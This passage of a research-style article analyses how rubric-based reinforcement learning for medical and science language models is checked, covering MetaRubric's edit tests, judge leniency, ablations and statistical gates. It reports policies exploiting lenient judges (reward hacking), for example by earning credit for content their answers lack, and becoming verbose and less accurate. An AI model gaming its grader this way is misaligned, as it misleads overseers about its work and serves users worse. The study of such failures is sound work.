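MetaRubric checks an edit by testing agreement. It adjusts weights and also rewrites criteria to prevent what Fan and Yoon call vacuous credit, which is credit a judge gives for information or actions missing from the response. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy answers only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

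Changing the weight wouldn't help if the wording is loose. A revision at the end of a training stage runs as follows:

1. The updater reads one of the policy's responses, the prompt, the current rubric and the initial rubric. It rewrites one unclear criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It may clarify a requirement but not add or weaken one.
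2. A reference judge decides whether held-out responses do what the original criterion describes. The responses come from 20 prompt pairs, each made up of a prompt and its copy with one changed fact. The reference judge doesn't see the proposal, and the updater sees neither the held-out responses nor the verdicts.
3. The system compares the verdicts under the current and the proposed wording with the reference verdicts. Agreement must rise by more than two percentage points.
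4. A separate review compares the proposal with the initial rubric and rejects it if the requirement has changed.

If either test fails, the current wording stays. Weight changes take effect without these tests.

With only twenty cases and one verdict per case, agreement changes in steps of five points, so requiring a two-point gain is the same as requiring any gain. Suppose a rewording doesn't improve agreement on average, but gives each case a 5% chance of bringing the verdict into line with the reference and a 5% chance of doing the opposite. It would pass the agreement test about 35% of the time. Requiring a net gain of three cases would cut this to about 4%.

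The held-out cases may also match the criterion poorly. A HealthBench criterion belongs to one conversation, so nearly all the held-out cases concern other patients. Checking whether an answer about a child's fever asks for the patient's location reveals little about the stent question. The problem is smaller on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, because every rubric there follows the same six-criterion template.

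Revisions changed a large part of the rubrics:

| Training set | Criteria | Revised at least once | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10,448 | 45.2% | 40.8 to 46.3 |
| PubMedQA | 2,949 | 29.8% | 14.3 to 18.2 |
| MMOral-RL (dental X-rays) | 8,672 | 60.6% | 16.9 to 22.5 |

Fan and Yoon don't report how many proposals failed the tests, so these shares measure how much changed but not how selective the tests were. The published settings are also hard to reconcile with the table. They allow at most one proposal per stage boundary. Even a boundary after every update would give only about 1,300 proposals on HealthBench, yet 4,727 criteria changed. Perhaps the limit applies to each prompt separately.

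### When the training judge supplies the reference

Fan and Yoon measured vacuous credit with a deletion test. They had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each of 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training. It deleted all the content that the criterion required from one copy, leaving generic statements, and deleted generic statements from the other, leaving the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

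| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

An ideal judge would score close to 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. If GPT-5.5 failed to delete everything relevant, the judges would look worse than they are. But they kept most of the awards, and occasional missed deletions would not easily explain so many.

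In MetaRubric's reported configuration, GPT-5.4-mini is the training judge and also proposes the revisions, reviews their meaning and supplies the reference verdicts, although the paper calls this last role a "reference panel". On a criterion's first revision, the current verdict and the reference verdict therefore come from the same model reading the same criterion under different instructions. Under the reference instructions, it should not reward generic reassurance, so the test may help make the criteria similarly strict. But the test can't reveal a mistake that GPT-5.4-mini makes under both sets of instructions.

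An invented example shows how such a test can approve the wrong edit. Ten of 20 held-out responses ask for the patient's location. The reference judge wrongly credits seven of the ten that don't, a rate close to the 69.8% in the deletion test. Under the current wording, the training judge credits five of the same ten, including four that the reference judge also credits.

| Wording | Credited, of the ten that don't ask | Agreement with the reference | Correct verdicts |
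|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | 80% | 75% |
| Looser ("considers") | 10 | 85% | 50% |
| Stricter ("explicitly asks") | 0 | 65% | 100% |

The agreement test accepts the looser wording and rejects the stricter one. The review of meaning should stop the looser wording, because it weakens the requirement, but nothing in the procedure would recover the stricter one. Testing on more responses wouldn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction.

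Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a policy exploits such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the policy's responses on the same rubrics. They then took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

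| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, about two-thirds of the policy's newly earned credit was for things that three stronger models couldn't find in its responses. If GPT-4o-mini had also checked the rubric edits, it would have counted that credit as success.

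A reference judge from another model family reduces the problem but may not remove it. GPT-5.4 sorted the 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0% the response met only part of the criterion, in 34.6% the judge gave credit for something the response didn't state, and in 29.4% the response was on the right topic but missed the precise claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, in nearly the same proportions. Different models therefore seem to make mistakes on the same kinds of criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues can't rule out that their three reference models share some of the errors.

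These causes also suggest useful edits, such as splitting a compound criterion or stating exactly what the response must say. Both edits leave less room for lenient grading.

### Faults the rubric doesn't mention

An accurate judge can still reward the wrong policy if the rubric has gaps. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three reference models compared the trained policy's responses with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

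On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the balance of the rubrics, in which criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight and criteria that require checking the truth or leaving something out carried 8.6%. They call the evidence correlational and trained only one policy per configuration.

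MetaRubric's agreement test would miss such a gap because its reference judge decides whether a response meets the existing criterion, not whether it is good. Its review of meaning would also block the obvious repair, adding a criterion against false claims, because that would be a new requirement. To find gaps, a check has to compare the rubric's rankings of responses with those of someone who judges each response as a whole, without the rubric.

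Reading the rubric's text takes less work but is unreliable. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, took 60 expert-written rubrics and damaged them in eight known ways, for example by deleting, merging or duplicating criteria. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect in each rubric or say it had none. The model was right in 56.7% of 540 cases and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Naming a defect is harder than approving a one-line edit, so these figures don't apply directly to MetaRubric's review.

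Their study also found a risk in using the initial rubric as a standard. A panel of simulated experts judged that the weights in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to favour the less essential criteria. A review that rejects departures from the initial rubric can leave this kind of mistake uncorrected.

### What revision added to MetaRubric's results

Fan and Yoon report PubMedQA gains of 6.00 to 20.40 percentage points over GRPO with a static judge. The test has 500 questions with yes, no or maybe answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge. They also compared against DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, variants of GRPO with different update rules.

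| Model | Untrained | GRPO, static judge | Best of the three variants | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beats the best variant by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, or one to nine questions. With Gemma-e2b, changing the update rule alone accounted for 19.2 points of the 20.4-point gain. Ordinary GRPO evidently worked badly with that model, so the largest headline figure mostly reflects a weak baseline.

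MetaRubric also differs from the baseline in ways other than its revisions. For each criterion, its judge scores whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. A cap also limits the reward if the response makes unsupported claims elsewhere. On every benchmark except PubMedQA, the policy also earns reward when a small model can answer factual questions from its response alone.

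Two sets of runs help separate the effects of revision from those of stricter scoring. The tests were HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, and MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays. The scores in the last two rows are calculated from the published drops.

| Version (Qwen3-4B family) | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a static judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
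| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| Without stricter scoring | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| With wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |

Freezing the rubric lowered performance by 3.17 and 4.40 points, while removing the stricter scoring lowered it by 1.22 and 2.59. Changing the rubric therefore seems to matter more than stricter scoring, although this comparison doesn't separate changes in wording from changes in weights. Fan and Yoon found that wording had the larger effect on HealthBench-Hard and weights had the larger effect on MMOral-OPG.

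The two effects can't be turned into shares of the total gain because they add up to 4.39 and 6.99 points, while the full method gained only 2.46 and 3.17 over GRPO. With a frozen rubric, the rest of the method did worse than GRPO alone. The other parts may lower performance unless the rubric adapts, or results may vary by a point or more from run to run. There are no ablation runs for PubMedQA, so its gains can't be divided between revision and scoring.

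Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh policy with MetaRubric's final rubric held fixed. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard and 21.78 on MMOral-OPG, improving on the untrained model by 5.0% and 20.7% as much as the full method did. They conclude that the sequence of updates is itself valuable. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that the fixed final rubric kept most of the benefit in AMARIS.

Both scores are slightly below those of the run that kept the initial rubric's wording and weights frozen, and further below those of GRPO with a static judge. Every wording change had passed the agreement test, but the wording changes and the unchecked weight changes together didn't produce a rubric that trained a better policy from the start. Each version was run only once, so the small differences are weak evidence, but they suggest that better agreement with a reference judge doesn't replace testing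 what a policy learns.

### What checks do to oscillation

Checking proposed edits can reduce reversals, which were far rarer in Wang and colleagues' runs with a check than without one. But the check's effectiveness depends on the cases it uses, and every edit in a cycle can pass a check that uses only recent outputs.

Suppose each case is a pair of answers, and a trusted person has chosen the better one. The table uses invented figures to show how often the rubric gives that answer the higher score.

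| Pairs | With a brevity criterion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Padded against concise | 90% | 50% |
| Terse against complete | 30% | 70% |
| Equal mix | 60% | 60% |

While the policy pads its answers, its recent outputs supply pairs of the first kind, and adding the brevity criterion raises agreement with the trusted judgements by 40 points. Once the policy has become terse, its outputs supply pairs of the second kind, and deleting the criterion raises agreement by the same amount. Both edits pass, and the trusted judgements are right both times. If the check uses an equal mix of the two kinds, neither edit passes, and the updater has to find a better one, such as adding a criterion that penalises repetition but not explanation.

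Reusing the same cases for every check also helps prevent accepted edits from being reversed. If the judge's verdicts on those cases never vary, an exact reversal always fails the check because it returns agreement to its earlier, lower value. Requiring each edit to raise agreement by a minimum margin also limits the number of edits. If agreement starts at 70% and each edit must add more than two points, at most 14 edits can pass before agreement reaches 100%. In practice the verdicts vary, so the margin must be larger than the resulting variation in agreement.

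However, the more often an updater uses one set of cases, the less a pass means. If each of 20 useless edits has a 5% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

On average, one of the 20 edits gets through. At the 35% pass rate in the earlier example, seven would. If each edit's chance were reduced to 0.25%, the probability of at least one getting through would fall below 5%. Doing this without rejecting useful edits would take many more cases.

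Repeated checks against the same held-out cases also let the updater learn from past decisions which kinds of edit pass. It can then gradually fit the rubric to those cases, even if it never sees them.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RubricWorld*, avoid this by using fresh cases in every round. They revise rubrics for a frozen model that grades student writing, so no policy is being trained, and they use human scores as the reference. They count the errors an edit corrects separately from the correct verdicts it spoils, because the two would offset each other in a single agreement figure. To pass, an edit must correct at least 80% of the targeted errors and spoil at most 8% of the correct verdicts, with confidence bounds supporting both.

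Such bounds require many more than 20 cases. If an edit spoils none of $n$ correct verdicts, the upper bound on its true rate of damage is $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of error. To bring this down to a limit $\epsilon$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

In an example from Pu and colleagues, a 5% error budget is split equally across four claims, so $\alpha = 0.0125$. With $\epsilon = 0.08$, the check requires at least 73 answers: 53 correct verdicts, none of which the edit may turn into an error, and 20 targeted errors, all of which it must correct. For the guarantee to hold jointly over five rounds, each round would need at least 99 answers.

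With GPT-5-mini as the grader, a simpler gate without confidence bounds led to an essay-scoring result of 46.0 on a 100-point agreement scale and turned 7.8% of correct verdicts wrong. With the stricter check, the figures were 45.1 and 3.2%. The direction of these differences is plausible, but the stated thresholds are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the selected edits corrected only 16.2% of targeted errors on average. Very few edits could have met the 80% requirement if that average is right.

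Pu and colleagues also show why an edit's old test result can't be reused once the rubric has changed. The same edit raised grading accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% when it followed one edit, but lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% when it followed another. This is only one example, but it means that restoring a rejected criterion may sometimes be right. Two edits that each pass against the current rubric also need to be tested together if both will take effect at once.

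Using fresh cases for each check removes the protection against exact reversals, because an edit and its opposite are checked on different samples. If neither makes a real difference, the chance that both pass is 0.25% when each check has a 5% error rate, but about 12% when the rate is 35%. Low error rates require large samples, which use up the supply of fresh cases faster. At 73 answers per check, the 1,500 answers that Pu and colleagues set aside for checking essay edits would last 20 rounds. One check at each of AMARIS's 400 training steps would use more than 29,000.
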